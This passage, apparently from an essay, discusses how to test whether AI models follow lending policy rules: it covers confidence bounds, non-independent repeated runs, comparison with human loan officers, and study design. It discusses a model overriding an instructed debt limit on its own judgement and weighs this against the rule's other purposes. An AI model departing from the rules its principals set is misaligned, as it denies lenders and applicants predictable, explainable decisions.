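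Only cases that the rule could affect count towards the bound for that rule. If the lender tests the new debt limit on 300 random applications and 6 percent of them fall between the old and new limits, only 18 cases test whether the change took effect. With no failures among those 18, the upper bound is about 15 percent. To bring the bound near 1 percent, the lender needs 300 applications between the limits, again with no failures. Similarly, the bound for a group of people depends on the number of cases from that group. With no failures among 30 self-employed applicants, the upper bound for self-employed applicants is 9.5 percent.

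Repeated runs are not independent cases. Simpson and colleagues calculated that, with no correct answers in 70 attempts, the chance of a correct answer was at most 4.19 percent. The formula is right, but the 70 attempts were ten repeats of seven cases. The results show that the model was consistently wrong about those seven, but they are much weaker evidence of how it would handle similar cases. Likewise, a lender that ran thirty applications ten times each would learn little about how the model would handle a thirty-first. Invented applications that differ only in a name or an amount have the same weakness.

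### Are people any better?

It is often fairer to compare an unfaithful model with a busy employee than with perfect application of the rule. Bazerbachi and colleagues cite an evaluation of medical imaging in several European countries, in which adherence to guidelines ranged from 58 to 86 percent. Voboril's loan checker found problems that the bank's reviewers had overlooked, although it also raised false alarms. Agarwal and colleagues cite an analysis of American mortgage records in which lenders gave "other" as the reason for denial more often to applicants of colour than to comparable white applicants.

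*Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* compared models with clinicians on written cases from Kenya. The models agreed more closely with medical guidelines, averaging between 4.25 and 4.72, while clinicians averaged 2.86. The ratings covered written answers, and clinicians may not write down every step they would take with a patient, but this probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

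A model that departs from a rule may also predict better than the rule does. A debt limit of 40 percent is crude, and a model that also uses an applicant's savings might correctly predict that someone with large savings and debt at 44 percent will repay. A lender that cares only about repayment could reasonably prefer the model's predictions. Flan-T5 similarly outscored the simple classifiers its instructions were based on.

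However, a rule can serve purposes other than prediction. The limit may come from a regulator, or the lender may want applicants to know in advance how to qualify. If the model does find better borrowers, the lender can change its policy openly and then explain its decisions truthfully. The argument for the model's judgement is stronger where the policy asks for judgement, as with "good on balance".

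A model's departures from instructions also have different effects from a person's. Loan officers vary, so an applicant whom one officer treats unfairly may do better with another, and a manager can ask an officer what happened. A model may make the same mistake for every similar applicant. But a consistent mistake is easier to find with a test and to fix for everyone, whereas retraining a hundred loan officers is slow.

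To compare loan officers, a model, and code that applies as much of the policy as possible, researchers would have to give all three the same applications. People who don't know which of them made each decision would then check it against the policy. Enough of the applications should involve exceptions and recent rule changes to show where each one fails, and the checkers should record which departures from the policy came with an explanation. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference as small as that between error rates of 5 and 3 percent, a study needs about 1,500 separate decisions from each source.

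It is harder to establish whether the model predicts better than the rule. A lender sees repayment only from people it approved, and its past decisions may also have changed the outcomes it recorded, which Zhang and Coston call decision dependency. If the lender never lent to applicants at 44 percent, its records cannot show how they would have repaid. To find out, the lender could approve a small random share of applicants the rule would deny, including some the model would approve and some it would not, and track their repayments. This costs money when the loans fail, and the lender must follow responsible-lending rules.

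The comparison should also include loan officers who use the model's recommendation, because many lenders would deploy it that way. Officers might catch the model's mistakes, or they might adopt its choices as readily as the analysts in Anthropic's farming study did.
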